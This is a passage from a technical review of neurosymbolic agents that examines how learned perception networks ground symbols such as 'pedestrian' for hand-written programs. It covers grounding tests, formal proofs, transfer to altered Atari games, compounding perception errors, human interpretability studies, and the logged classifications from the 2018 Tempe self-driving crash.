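This equals 1 only when one digit is certainly 1 and the other certainly 0, so the network has to commit to one pair.

An ensemble avoids the problem if one network chooses (0, 1) and another chooses (1, 0), since their average gives each of those pairs a probability of 0.5 and the impossible pairs 0. The software has to average the probabilities of whole pairs. If it averages each digit's probabilities separately and then multiplies them, the impossible pairs each get 0.25 again.

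*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) introduces NeSyDM, which solves the problem with one network. It starts with all the symbols hidden and fills them in over several steps, taking into account the ones it has already filled in. In the XOR example, it can set the first digit to 0 or 1 with equal probability, then set the second to the opposite. Each of the two possible pairs then has probability 0.5, and the impossible pairs have probability 0.

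The table shows results, in percentages, for two digit-addition tasks whose training data leave the digits ambiguous. The NeSyDM version shown encourages the network to spread its probability over every combination of digits that gives the right sum.

| Method | Four equations: symbols correct | Four equations: calibration error | Even or odd pairs: symbols correct | Even or odd pairs: calibration error |
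|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 42.8 | 69.4 | 0.4 | 81.0 |
| bears | 43.3 | 36.8 | 0.5 | 28.8 |
| NeSyDM | 71.2 | 4.6 | 20.3 | 2.6 |

The training data cannot show which reading is correct, so NeSyDM's higher accuracy is presumably a by-product of considering several readings, one of which is right. Its advantage also disappeared on real driving scenes, where its calibration error was 18.9%, compared with 16.0% for bears and 38.9% for DeepProbLog.

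NeSyDM can handle many more symbols than most earlier methods. In one test, it estimated how hard each of the 900 cells on a map was to cross, and a fixed route planner then found the easiest path. It got 97.4% of the paths right. But none of these experiments involved an agent that learns from rewards. Training 5 to 10 such agents could take a lot of compute, and each would collect different experience, so they might disagree for reasons unrelated to the program.

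### Changing a symbol or changing the scene

An inspector can also overwrite a symbol in a running agent, for instance by turning `pedestrian` on when the road is clear, and see whether the car stops. With a fixed program, the code already shows whether the car should stop, and the result would be the same if the network had never been trained. The test can still find programming errors or a hidden route by which the image affects the action. It is more informative when a learned stage replaces the program, because nobody knows in advance how that stage uses the symbols.

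To test grounding, the inspector has to change the scene and watch the symbols. The table shows the expected results for a correct network and for the swapping and merging networks described above.

| Change to the scene | Correct network | Swapping network | Merging network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a pedestrian to a clear road | `pedestrian` turns on | `red_light` turns on | `red_light` turns on |
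| Add a red light to a clear road | `red_light` turns on | `pedestrian` turns on | `red_light` turns on |
| Add a red light where there is already a pedestrian | `red_light` turns on | `pedestrian` turns on | nothing changes |

The car stops in every case, so the inspector can see the difference only by looking at the symbols. The inspector should also try changes that should have no effect, such as making the road wet.

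Tests that alter a scene need no labelled data set, because the inspector knows what has changed. They can also show which of two things that usually occur together the network is responding to. If nearly every test image with a pedestrian also has a red light, a confusion matrix may not show that the network relies on the light to detect the pedestrian. Removing the light and keeping the pedestrian would show this.

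In the Minecraft task of collecting wood, a useful test would be to move both the agent and the block one column to the right. Both column symbols should increase by 1. If the network instead measures columns from whichever object is further left, neither symbol will change, even though the agent can still collect the wood.

Such tests are easy in a simulator. They are harder with photographs, because the network may react to traces of the editing instead of the added object, and staging real scenes takes time. A few successful tests are also weak evidence about how the network will behave in scenes that look very different.

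### Formal proofs about symbols

A formal proof can cover every input of a given kind, while tests cover only a limited number of cases. But a rule such as "always stop for pedestrians" is hard to state mathematically, because nobody has a formula that picks out the images with a pedestrian. In 2022, Xie, Kersting and Neider proposed *neuro-symbolic verification*, which uses a neural network to supply the missing definition. The proof then shows that the system being checked stops whenever this network detects a pedestrian. In a 2023 follow-up, Abu Zaid, Diekmann and Neider aimed to restrict such proofs to inputs that resemble real data, since most possible arrangements of pixels are meaningless noise.

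Marconato and colleagues warn that wrongly grounded symbols undermine such proofs. Suppose an ambulance's program lets it drive on in an emergency only if `pedestrian` is off. It is easy to prove that the ambulance never drives on in an emergency when `pedestrian` is on. The proof depends only on the program, so it holds for any perception network, even the one with swapped symbols that lets the ambulance drive towards a pedestrian. It therefore doesn't show that the ambulance obeys the safety rule, which is about people rather than the variable `pedestrian`.

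A proof about the agent's behaviour around pedestrians is circular if the agent's own network defines "pedestrian". The proof would be more meaningful if the definition came from a separate network trained on labelled pedestrians. It would then connect the agent's behaviour to an independent detector, and an inspector could measure that detector's errors on labelled images. But the two networks might still share mistakes, for example if both learned from the same faulty labels.

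The inspector can check the grounding completely in a very small world. In the Minecraft pose task, this would mean running the network on all 100 images and comparing its most probable symbols with the true poses. No one can test every scene on a real road, so the inspector has to combine a proof about the program with a measured error rate for the network. If the program always stops when `pedestrian` is on, and the network detects the pedestrian in 99% of the scenes that contain one, the car will stop in at least 99% of those scenes. This estimate holds only for scenes like the ones in the test.

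## Whether the symbols carry over to new tasks and conditions

People who build two-part agents usually want them to work beyond the test scenes. They may want to connect a trained perception network to a new program, connect an existing program to a new network, or run the same agent in a world that looks or behaves differently. If the symbols are correctly grounded, the expected result differs in each case.

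| Change | What follows if the old symbols were correct | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New program, same network | The agent acts as the new program would with the true symbols | The program may need a feature that has no symbol, or combinations the network rarely saw |
| New network, same program | The agent acts as before if the new network's symbols are correct too | The new network may learn a different grounding |
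| Same agent, new rules | The symbols stay correct | The program may be wrong under the new rules |
| Same agent, new appearance | Nothing, because the network has not seen such images | The network may misread the scene |

### New programs for an old network

Suppose a network has learned the map α from true symbols to reported ones. A new program ρ′ then receives α(g) in place of g, so it always acts correctly only if

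ρ′(α(g)) = ρ′(g) for every g in the new task.

Training through the old program enforces this condition only for that program, which is why the network with swapped symbols became dangerous in the ambulance. The network that reports every hazard as a red light alone would be worse, because in an emergency the ambulance would drive on whenever a pedestrian was present, not only when the pedestrian was the only hazard.

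*End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Architecture for Image-to-Image Reasoning Tasks* (Agarwal, Shenoy and Mausam, 2021) describes a digit reader trained through a fixed Sudoku solver, using pictures of finished puzzles but no digit labels. Sudoku's rules ignore the digits' numerical values, so all 9! = 362,880 ways of naming the nine digits solve the puzzles equally well. In the system trained on easy puzzles, symbol 1 stood for handwritten 7s and symbol 2 for 5s. An addition program connected to that network would read 7 + 5 as 1 + 2 and return 3.

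Marconato and colleagues point out that digits learned from a limited set of sums would also fail at multiplication and at sums with other digits. An average symbol score can hide this failure. In their experiments with products, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks had fairly good symbol scores but always misread one of the digits. Any new program that depends on that digit would fail. Labels can also pass on errors. In the driving data, annotators had often marked the features that permit a left turn as absent, and every version of DeepProbLog learned to report them as absent, including those trained with symbol labels.

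These results measure the symbols, and the failures on second tasks follow from them. Fewer studies score the symbols directly under changed conditions. The odd-or-even classifier failed on a new kind of digit pair, though its program was learned as well as its perception. Penkov and Ramamoorthy's pose network carried over to the wood task after further training, and the world model of Andreoni and colleagues worked with new rules for a door without further training.

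### New goals and more objects for a robot

*Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (Keller, Tanneberg and Peters, 2025) tested a simulated robot arm that learned three tasks from demonstrations: building a bridge from blocks, pouring tea into cups and placing them on a tray, and painting blocks and putting them in a box. The system looks for positions that objects repeatedly hold relative to each other while at rest, and treats each cluster of positions as a possible relation, such as "cup on tray". It then chooses relations that divide the demonstrations into many short stages without creating too many kinds of action. It uses the changes between stages to work out when each action is possible and what it achieves, and trains a small network to perform each one. A standard planner puts the actions in order.

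The tests had three levels of difficulty. The first changed where the objects started. The second also changed the goals, for example by asking for new combinations of colours or teas. The third used more objects than any demonstration had. With 300 demonstrations, the system had a high success rate at all three levels on every task.

One baseline replaced the planner with a network that chose the next action from the current state and the goal. It failed with new goals and with more objects. Another baseline kept the planner but selected relations by a different criterion. It ended up with more relations and more complicated actions, and it transferred less well.

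This is good evidence that a planner can combine familiar actions to reach unfamiliar goals, but little evidence about perception, because the robot received the exact position and properties of each object instead of an image. Keller and colleagues named the relations only after training, by looking at overlaid pictures of the states in which each relation was true.

Rules about objects can also work when a game has more objects than the training data did. *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (2026) trained agents on Seaquest data with at most one or two objects of each type, and the rule-based agents transferred better to games with more objects than the neural baselines did. A rule such as "if a diver is to the left, move left" applies to each diver, so it needs no change when there are more divers.

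### Reusable programs for computer tasks

*Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (Suh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves a repeated task in office software as a program. Code fixes the order of the steps, the loops and the variables. Neural models handle whatever depends on the screen, such as finding a button from a description or deciding whether "slide is solid blue" is true. Each true-or-false answer acts as a symbol whose intended meaning is written in English. The model that gives the answer does not learn this meaning from the program's success.

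Language models write these programs. An ordinary agent first attempts the task, and a model turns its actions into code. Other models then judge trial runs, locate the first mistake and rewrite the code. To test reuse, Suh and colleagues refined programs on altered versions of a task, froze them, and ran them three times on the original task, which they had held back. The table shows how often all three runs succeeded. AutoRPA, an earlier system, also turns an agent's actions into scripts.

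| What varied | Task families | New system | AutoRPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details of the request | 40 | 55.0% | 37.5% |
| Starting state of the computer | 35 | 60.0% | 51.4% |

When the request varied, programs that read the new values from it transferred much more often than those that kept values from training. When the starting state varied, programs that edited files or used typed commands did better than those that only clicked through the screen, so some of the successful transfer came from avoiding perception.

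Both lessons should apply to hand-written programs, since a frozen program runs the same way whoever wrote it. The success rates are less likely to carry over. They include tasks for which the system never produced a working program, though a competent programmer might have written one. On the other hand, few programmers would test and repair each script on several variants.

### Altered Atari games

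Researchers can change an Atari game's appearance and rules separately. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) introduced HackAtari, which alters a game by editing its memory while it runs. Most of the changes make the game easier or affect only its colours. The table shows typical scores for PPO and IMPALA, two agents that learned from pixels in the original games.

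| Game and change | PPO: original | PPO: altered | IMPALA: original | IMPALA: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still as the ball approaches the agent | 18 | −15 | 9 | 6 |
| Freeway: all cars stop | 31 | 8 | 33 | 35 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 13,525 | 0 | 6,244 | 0 |
| Boxing: the agent's boxer is red | 99 | −1 | 94 | −3 |

About 130 people also played, each trying one game and one altered version of it. Their average scores rose on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games. The comparison slightly favours people, because they had 15 minutes with the altered game and could learn as they played, while the agents could not learn during play.

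Agents that receive objects instead of raw pixels coped well with new colours. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) describes an approach in which the agent sees only the pixels belonging to objects. In Boxing, such an agent's score fell from 94 to 80 when its boxer turned red. Other agents received a list of objects and positions from a separate tool, so colours could not affect them. Their robustness is therefore weak evidence about learned perception.

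The object-based agents still lost much of their score under most changes to the rules. SCoBots that chose actions with decision trees did best, losing less than 30% in nine of the 15 games. Since these agents started with a list of objects, many of their failures probably came from the learned policy rather than from wrong symbols. In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, so an agent can learn to use the paddle's height as a guide to the ball's. Its policy then relies on the wrong symbol, even if its symbols for the ball and the opponent are both right.

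A hand-written rule that moves the paddle to the ball's height would not have this problem, but other hand-written rules could fail. In Freeway, for example, a program that waits for each car to pass would wait forever in front of a stopped car.

In *JAXtari* (October 2026), Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues reported similar results for PPO agents on 15 rebuilt Atari games. The pixel-based agents scored lower under most changes, including simplifications and new images for the characters. The researchers warn that some changes alter the goal, the difficulty or the best strategy, so a lower score does not necessarily mean the agent relied on a shortcut. For example, HackAtari's version of Bank Heist adds police cars that constantly chase the player but also gives a larger reward for each robbery. They recommend reporting changes to appearance, game dynamics and rewards separately, and distinguishing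 easier versions from harder ones.

JAXtari can also move the ladders in Kangaroo, which HackAtari could not. Moving them would be a useful test of an agent whose program plans a route from the ladders' positions, but neither study tested an agent with a complete hand-written program.

### How perception errors add up

Even a correctly grounded network makes occasional mistakes, and a program that uses many symbols at once is exposed to all of them. If a network reads each cell of a map correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it reads all 50 cells correctly is

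0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605.

About four maps in ten will contain an error. To get 95% of maps completely right, the network would need about 99.9% accuracy on each cell.

Agarwal and colleagues also trained a network to read mazes in which a handwritten 1 marks a wall and a 0 marks an open cell. A standard algorithm then finds the shortest path through the maze as the network read it. Whether the program fails depends on which cells the network misread. In the table, the fourth column is calculated from the cell accuracy, assuming independent errors. The last column is for a value iteration network, a neural system designed to learn planning.

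| Maze | Cells | Cells correct | Chance of a fully correct map | Mazes solved | Neural baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 49 | 99.95% | 98% | 99.4% | 96.9% |
| 13 × 13 | 169 | 99.91% | 86% | 99.1% | 29.2% |
| 19 × 19 | 361 | 99.96% | 87% | 97.7% | 4.4% |
| 28 × 28 | 784 | 99.81% | 23% | 95.5% | – |
| 43 × 43 | 1,849 | 99.89% | 13% | 93.9% | – |

The network misread two cells on average in the largest mazes, but the program still found the right path in 94% of those mazes. A misread cell changes the result only if it blocks the shortest path or opens a shorter one, and most misread cells do neither.

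Sudoku tolerates fewer misreadings, because one wrong digit spoils the solution. On easy puzzles, the network read 98.56% of the symbols correctly and the system solved 65.4% of the puzzles, the rate that independent errors would produce with 29 given digits. On hard puzzles, the figures were 96.52% and 61.0%. A puzzle with only one solution needs at least 17 given digits, and independent errors on 17 digits would leave at most 55% of puzzles without a misread digit. Because the system solved more than that, the errors probably clustered in certain puzzles, leaving more puzzles with none.

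The same study replaced the original network with one trained on labelled digits, without changing the programs. The system then solved 93.5% of the largest mazes and 70.0% of the hard Sudoku puzzles. On the mazes, the new network made fewer than half as many cell errors as the original, but the system solved no more mazes, so cell accuracy alone is a poor guide to which network suits a program.

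### Agents that look again

The maze program reads the board only once. The grid agent and the PacMan-Maze agent read a new image before every move, so they can recover from many mistakes. Suppose an agent is eight squares from its goal and reads its position correctly 90% of the time. If it needed eight correct readings in a row, it would succeed only 43% of the time. If it instead replans after each move, and each misreading sends it back one square, it gains 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 squares per move on average and arrives after about ten moves.

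This works only if the errors vary and the agent can undo their effects. If the network always misreads the same square, the agent could go back and forth forever. The grid agent draws its symbols at random, so it may escape this loop unless the network gives the wrong symbol a probability close to 1. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian may hit them before it can correct the error.

Keller and colleagues' robot looks again during each action and continues until the action has had its intended effect. But it follows a sequence of actions planned at the start, and the researchers leave recovery from failures to future work.

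The computer-use experiments compare saved programs with agents that choose every action from the current screen. With GPT-5.6 Terra on a standard set of tasks, the agent succeeded in slightly more single runs (55.9% against 53.6%), but the saved programs succeeded in all three runs far more often (50.4% against 34.6%). On workflows that take skilled people more than an hour on average, the agent succeeded in all three runs more often (22.4% against 16.8%). These runs averaged 158 steps, and Suh and colleagues found that the programs made mistakes when they had to recompute values that the agent had read from the screen.

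They also added a vision model that checks the screen before each action that would change something. To test it, they ran correct programs from unexpected starting states, which produced 24 actions that the checker should have blocked. How well the check worked depended on the model used. One model let 17 of the actions through. Another let only 6 through, but it wrongly interrupted between 9% and 25% of correct runs, depending on the setting.

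### How much comes from the symbols

Many of these gains could come from the knowledge in the program, as with the head start in PacMan-Maze. The maze results suggest this. The neural baseline had to learn route-finding from 1,000 mazes of each size, while the other system started with an exact algorithm. This is probably the main reason the gap between them grew so quickly with maze size.

The robot study better separates the contribution of planning from that of well-chosen symbols, and shows that both helped. Without the planner, the robot could not reach new goals, even though it still had separate networks for its actions. It also did worse when it had the planner but less suitable relations. In the altered Atari games, agents with object symbols but no written program maintained their performance when colours changed, but usually not when the rules changed.

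Written or extracted knowledge can help even when a neural network chooses the actions. *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (Murari, Veronese and Meli, 2026) used partial logical rules learned in easy tasks to guide a neural agent in harder ones. One version shifted the agent's action probabilities towards what the rules recommended, and the other added a term to its training loss. Both learned faster than ordinary PPO and a reward-machine baseline, even when the rules were imperfect. The knowledge carried over to the harder tasks, but the resulting policy was still a neural network that could not be read as a program.

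A cleaner experiment would test four agents on the same altered versions of one game, combining either true or learned symbols with either a written or a learned program. If the written program failed even with true symbols, the program would be at fault, whereas if it failed only with learned symbols, perception would be.

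## Whether the symbols help people understand and audit an agent

The best evidence that symbols help people would be an experiment in which people who can see the symbols predict an agent's actions, find planted faults or correct mistakes better than people who can't.

Most papers offer much less. Their authors usually print a few programs and claim that people can interpret them, as *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, 2023) points out. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reviewed research on temporal logic, a notation for rules about what must happen and when. It found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret such rules, but none had tested the claim on anyone except its own authors.

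### Predicting an agent's actions

Studies with human participants are rare, and several of them test prediction. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), 231 people recruited online predicted an agent's actions using a decision tree, a program or one of two written descriptions. People using the tree averaged about one more correct answer than those using either description. But people rated the better of the two descriptions as more useful than the tree, and those with little computing experience also predicted more accurately with that description. So asking people how useful a format is can't replace testing how well they predict with it, and the best format depends on the reader.

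Some studies collect only opinions. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, asked 19 machine-learning practitioners to rate four kinds of policy for the game Pong, but not to predict or repair anything. The practitioners gave the highest ratings to the paper's own method, which copies a neural policy into a short Python program.

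A prediction test can also measure how hard a model is to calculate by hand, rather than how much its symbols help. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), 15 people worked out the decisions of a decision tree, a decision list and a small neural network on the cart-pole task. The tree needs only a few comparisons, while the network needs arithmetic, so any difference in results between them could reflect the effort of calculating, whether or not names such as "pole angle" help.

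*ReShap* (2026) makes this problem especially clear. In its human study, 50 people read a decision tree for Ms. Pac-Man and worked out which action it would choose in four situations. The tree's inputs were 16 numbers from a neural network, and nobody knew what any of them meant. One worked example goes like this:

1. F13 is 6.81, which is above 0.81, so go right.
2. F7 is 0.00, which is below 1.97, so go left.
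3. F11 is 11.71, which is below 20.08, so go left and choose action 7.

Anyone can follow these steps, but they don't show whether Ms. Pac-Man is chasing a pellet or fleeing a ghost. The researchers also had a language model explain the decision in plain English, and its explanation was that F13 was above its threshold while F7 and F11 were below theirs.

The same method produced a much more informative tree for a game about landing a spacecraft, where the inputs are physical quantities. That tree fires the main engine when the craft is falling fast enough and not rotating much to one side, a rule that readers can compare with what a sensible pilot would do. A prediction test would not show that this tree is more informative, because people can trace either tree equally well.

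The printed trees are also only three levels deep, while the trees that earned the reported scores are larger. All of them imitate a neural policy, so they explain it only as far as they match it. In one version of the landing game, the tree chose the same action as the neural policy in 78% of states but earned only 45.6% of the policy's return. A task program doesn't have this problem because it chooses the agent's actions itself.

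### Finding mistakes in rules

An auditor needs to know whether a program could ever do something dangerous, which is harder than tracing a single decision. Siu and colleagues tested a task of this kind by showing 62 people a simple game of capture the flag on a grid, along with rules for one team's movements. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, at least one would lose, or no plan could obey the rules.

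On average, participants got 45% of the answers right. Half of the rule sets were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards that answer, and were usually right about valid rules but usually wrong about rules that allowed a loss. They were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

Translating the formulas into English, drawing them as trees, or using simpler rules made no significant difference. Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat, but only 13 participants had much of it. This group was also particularly prone to overconfidence.

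Participants failed to work out what the rules allowed, even though the symbols referred to places on a map they could see and so were perfectly grounded. An auditor of a two-part agent would face the same difficulty, in addition to any doubts about the agent's perception.

None of these experiments tested an agent in which a learned perception network feeds a hand-written program, and none included a wrongly grounded symbol for people to find. They are evidence about how well people read programs, which is only part of auditing such an agent.

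### Substitutes for human participants

Because studies with people are slow and expensive, some researchers use automatic measures instead. Bashir and colleagues had one copy of GPT-4 explain a program without programming jargon, and another rebuild the program from the explanation alone. A third copy checked the explanation for jargon. The score depends on how closely the rebuilt program behaves like the original.

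Bashir and colleagues tried this on ten ordinary C programs and on programs that did the same jobs but had won a contest for obscure code. They also added useless lines to programs that play a strategy game. The less readable programs got lower scores, as they should. But a language model may know much more about programming or strategy games than the intended reader does, and Bashir and colleagues still regard user studies as the gold standard.

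*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) proposes evaluating policies by how long they take to run and how much memory they use. Kohler and colleagues had already evaluated policies by speed. Their Python programs took an average of 79 microseconds per decision, compared with 466 for neural networks.

All these measures depend only on the policy, not on what its inputs refer to. If a driving network used its pedestrian symbol for red lights and its red-light symbol for pedestrians, the program would be just as short, fast and easy to rebuild. A designer can use the measures to choose between two programs, but not to detect a wrong grounding.

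### The Pong agent that watched its opponent

The best-known case of readable rules exposing a fault comes from Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They trained an early version of SCoBots, the agents that calculate relations between objects before choosing an action, and converted the learned policy into a decision tree. In Pong, the tree often chose a move by comparing the vertical positions of the two paddles, and it largely ignored the ball.

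This works because the opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that the correlation between their vertical positions is above 99%. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle a more reliable guide.

The researchers then tested their reading of the tree by making the opponent invisible while letting it keep playing. The agent's score fell to the level of random play. Ordinary neural agents failed in the same way, so reading the tree had helped uncover a weakness in unreadable agents too. Heat maps of what the neural agents responded to had not revealed this weakness, since they highlighted both paddles and the ball, which looked sensible.

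Delfosse and colleagues corrected the fault by removing the opponent from the list of objects and training the agent again. The new agent could play both the normal game and the version with an invisible opponent.

This is good evidence that a readable policy can help experts find a real fault. However, the experts had designed the system themselves, and the study did not measure whether other people would have noticed the fault or how long they would have taken.

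The diagnosis also depended on correct symbols. The agent received object positions from the game's memory, so "enemy" referred to the enemy. If a network had instead learned the symbols from the rewards of ordinary Pong, it could have put the opponent's height in the slot for the ball and lost very little reward, since the two heights are nearly the same. The tree would then have appeared to follow the ball, so a reader would have seen nothing wrong, but the agent would still have failed once its opponent disappeared.

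### Repairing behaviour by editing rules

Kohler and colleagues found a quicker repair for the same fault. One of the six tests in their Pong program used the opponent's vertical position, `Enemy.y`. They replaced it with `Ball.y` without retraining anything. The edited program played the original game as well as before, and its score no longer dropped when the opponent stood still after returning the ball.

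They also edited a program for Seaquest, in which a submarine should rescue divers. The game gives more immediate rewards for shooting enemies, so the agent rarely brought divers to the surface. The researchers added one line at the top of the program, telling the submarine to go up if `diver_0.x` was above zero. The agent then rescued at least one diver in 98.5% of cases, up from 18.6%. The edit is short, but the editor has to know what a value above zero means for that variable, which the name doesn't explain.

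Rules can also be hard to understand when they use familiar names. In another experiment, Kohler and colleagues copied an expert's schedule for fertilizing maize, which applies set amounts 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. Their program reproduced every decision, but its first condition is whether the amount of nitrogen minus the number of days since planting is below −17.5. That difference has no obvious meaning, and the original schedule is much easier to check.

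Baugh and colleagues edited the rules of their corridor agent, whose symbols have labels such as `a_3` instead of meaningful names. They made two versions of the task that changed how an episode ends. The agent had to use its "toggle" action from the square in front of the goal in one version, and while standing on the goal in the other. An ordinary neural agent failed at both unless it was retrained. After the researchers rewrote a few rules, their agent finished both in the fewest possible steps. They could also put the edited rules back into the neural network, which runs faster than the logic program.

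One of the new rules makes the agent toggle if `a_1` and `a_12` are true and `a_3` is false. To write it, the editors had to know which views of the corridor make each symbol true. So a repair doesn't require descriptive names, provided that someone can find out what the symbols respond to. Finding this out is manageable in a corridor with a three-by-three field of view, but would be much harder with photographs.

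In all these cases the researchers repaired their own agents. The results show that a small edit can be enough, but they don't show how often another person would choose the right edit, or notice if it caused a new problem.

### Rules that choose between skills

Rules that select every single movement can become too long to read. Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, therefore let the rules choose between skills, such as fighting or rescuing divers, and leave the movements to neural networks. Their program for Seaquest is short:

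- If oxygen is low or all the divers are on board, go to the surface.
- Otherwise, if an enemy is close, fight.
- Otherwise, if a diver is available, rescue the diver.
- Otherwise, fight.

The program has four rules and needs three checks per decision on average. An earlier system that used rules to pick individual movements had 16 rules and needed about 24 checks. The new program is smaller partly because its rules don't pick individual movements, so a reader can find out why the submarine began a rescue but not why it turned left during one.

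The skill name `rescue_divers` refers to a neural network and doesn't guarantee that the network rescues anyone. There is some reason to trust the name here, because each skill had its own reward during training and the agents with these rules rescued more divers than ordinary neural agents did.

A language model drafted the rules and rewards from the game's manual, and people then checked and adjusted them. A second version lets several rules apply at once and uses a learned network to choose among the permitted skills. This makes it more flexible, but its rules only partly explain its choices. Both versions received the objects directly instead of finding them in images. Emunds and colleagues leave a user study to future work.

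### Written explanations of equations

INSIGHT, the Atari agent whose perception network learns from vision models, chooses actions with equations that few people would want to read, so Luo and colleagues had GPT-4 explain them. The prompt describes the game, the equations and the meaning of each coordinate. For an explanation of a particular move, the prompt also includes the current coordinates and how strongly a small change in each would affect the choice.

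GPT-4's first explanations of the policy were empty remarks about its complexity. They improved when the researchers made it work through the equations in stages and tie its claims to the numbers. It then wrote that a decision in Pong depended more on the opponent's paddle than on the ball, which fits the fault Delfosse and colleagues had found.

The same explanation got the movement of the agent's own paddle wrong, possibly because the predicted coordinates jumped between frames. Another explanation described a pattern that was hard to confirm from the equations. Luo and colleagues present these as examples and do not measure how often the explanations are right.

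Kohler and colleagues also object that a language model has already learned how people play Pong. It might therefore describe a sensible strategy without working out what the equations do. One could test this by giving the model equations from a deliberately faulty agent, or by replacing the coordinate names with meaningless labels. If the explanation still described good play, it would be useless for an audit. Newer models would probably make fewer arithmetic errors, but they have also learned at least as much about the game.

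### Named concepts in a real car

Driving offers evidence from outside games. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, modified a car's neural planner so that it scored possible paths using values for named situations, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". A screen showed these values to the safety driver during tests on closed roads. Three incidents changed what the driver believed:

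- The car kept stopping near a pick-up area. The driver blamed the area, but the screen indicated that the car was close to another vehicle. When the driver moved it away from some parked cars, it drove on.
- The car braked beside a traffic cone. The screen indicated a stopped vehicle, although there wasn't one. The researchers removed the cone, and the car braked in the same place.
- The car stopped safely for a cyclist, but the value for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver became more cautious. It later turned out that the planner had ignored the cyclist and chosen paths that would have hit them. A separate set of safety rules had stopped the car.

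The third case is the most useful for an audit because a named value gave the driver a reason to doubt successful stops that had hidden a dangerous fault.

In a follow-up study, 120 people saw simulations of these events online and rated how far they agreed with the driver's first, mistaken belief. The average rating was 3.37 among those who saw the car's explanations and 5.46 among those who saw generic ones. The difference is large, but no group saw a false explanation, so the study can't distinguish people who understood the car better from people who would have believed whatever the screen showed.

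In a separate test, when the system reported a situation, it was right only 23% of the time on average. Yet the modified planner drove almost exactly as well as the original, which leakage could explain. Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally faithful because the planner scores paths from these values alone. That is true of the numbers, but it doesn't guarantee that their names describe what they contain.

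### What investigators learned from the Tempe crash

Many self-driving cars have fed the output of learned perception into planning software whose rules were written by engineers. In March 2018, an Uber test car of this kind killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings on the crash in 2019 as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The car had recorded how its software classified each object, so the investigators could reconstruct the last few seconds before the crash.

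| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unidentified object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternately vehicle and unidentified object | alternately stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unidentified object | stationary, partly in the car's path |
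| 1.2 | bicycle | moving into the car's path |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. But the wrong class was only part of the problem, since a car should also brake for a bicycle or a vehicle that crosses its path.

The handover from perception to planning made the error much worse. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its movement. Although the software had tracked the object crossing the road for more than four seconds, it repeatedly treated the object as new and standing still. When it did predict a collision, another rule delayed its response for one second to avoid braking hard for false alarms, and by then it was too late to stop.

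The investigators found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while looking at a phone, and they criticized Uber's safety procedures. The log helped them explain the software's part in the crash. A record of only the camera images and the steering would not have shown whether the car had detected Herzberg. The logged classes showed that it had detected her early, and the planning rules explained why it did not act. The classes were useful even though they were wrong, because investigators could compare them with what was on the road.

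### Keeping intermediate outputs in end-to-end cars

Some developers have since moved to end-to-end networks, which learn to turn camera images directly into driving. In a talk at the ICCV computer-vision conference in October 2025, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's self-driving software, argued that a fixed list of symbols between perception and planning leaves out too much. Examples in the talk included chickens crossing a road, which the car should wait for, and geese staying where they were, which it should drive around. Defining a symbol for every such difference is hard. Elluswamy added that an end-to-end network can still produce readable outputs, such as a three-dimensional map of its surroundings.

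Waymo argued for a mixture of learned and explicit representations in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025). Its networks pass learned features to one another and train together, but they also produce explicit objects and road layouts, which other software can use to check the planned route. In January 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described a car that runs an end-to-end model alongside an older, traceable driving system and falls back on the older system when the model is less reliable.

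For an audit, it matters whether the agent uses its readable output to choose actions. In a two-part agent, a log of the symbols contains all the information the program received from perception. An end-to-end network can display a pedestrian correctly and still choose its route using other features that don't represent the pedestrian. In Kenny and colleagues' example, the car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable input for that information. Someone who looked only at the detected objects would have concluded that the planner had the information it needed to avoid the cyclist.

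Readable outputs that a network produces alongside its action are still worth keeping because they can reveal that it failed to detect something, though they are weaker evidence of why it acted.

### Familiar names and unearned trust

Calling a symbol `pedestrian` may lead people to assume that it detects pedestrians, whereas with an obscure number it would at least be obvious that someone needs to investigate. McDermott complained about such "wishful mnemonics" in 1976, but now an auditor may rely on the name to decide whether a car is safe.

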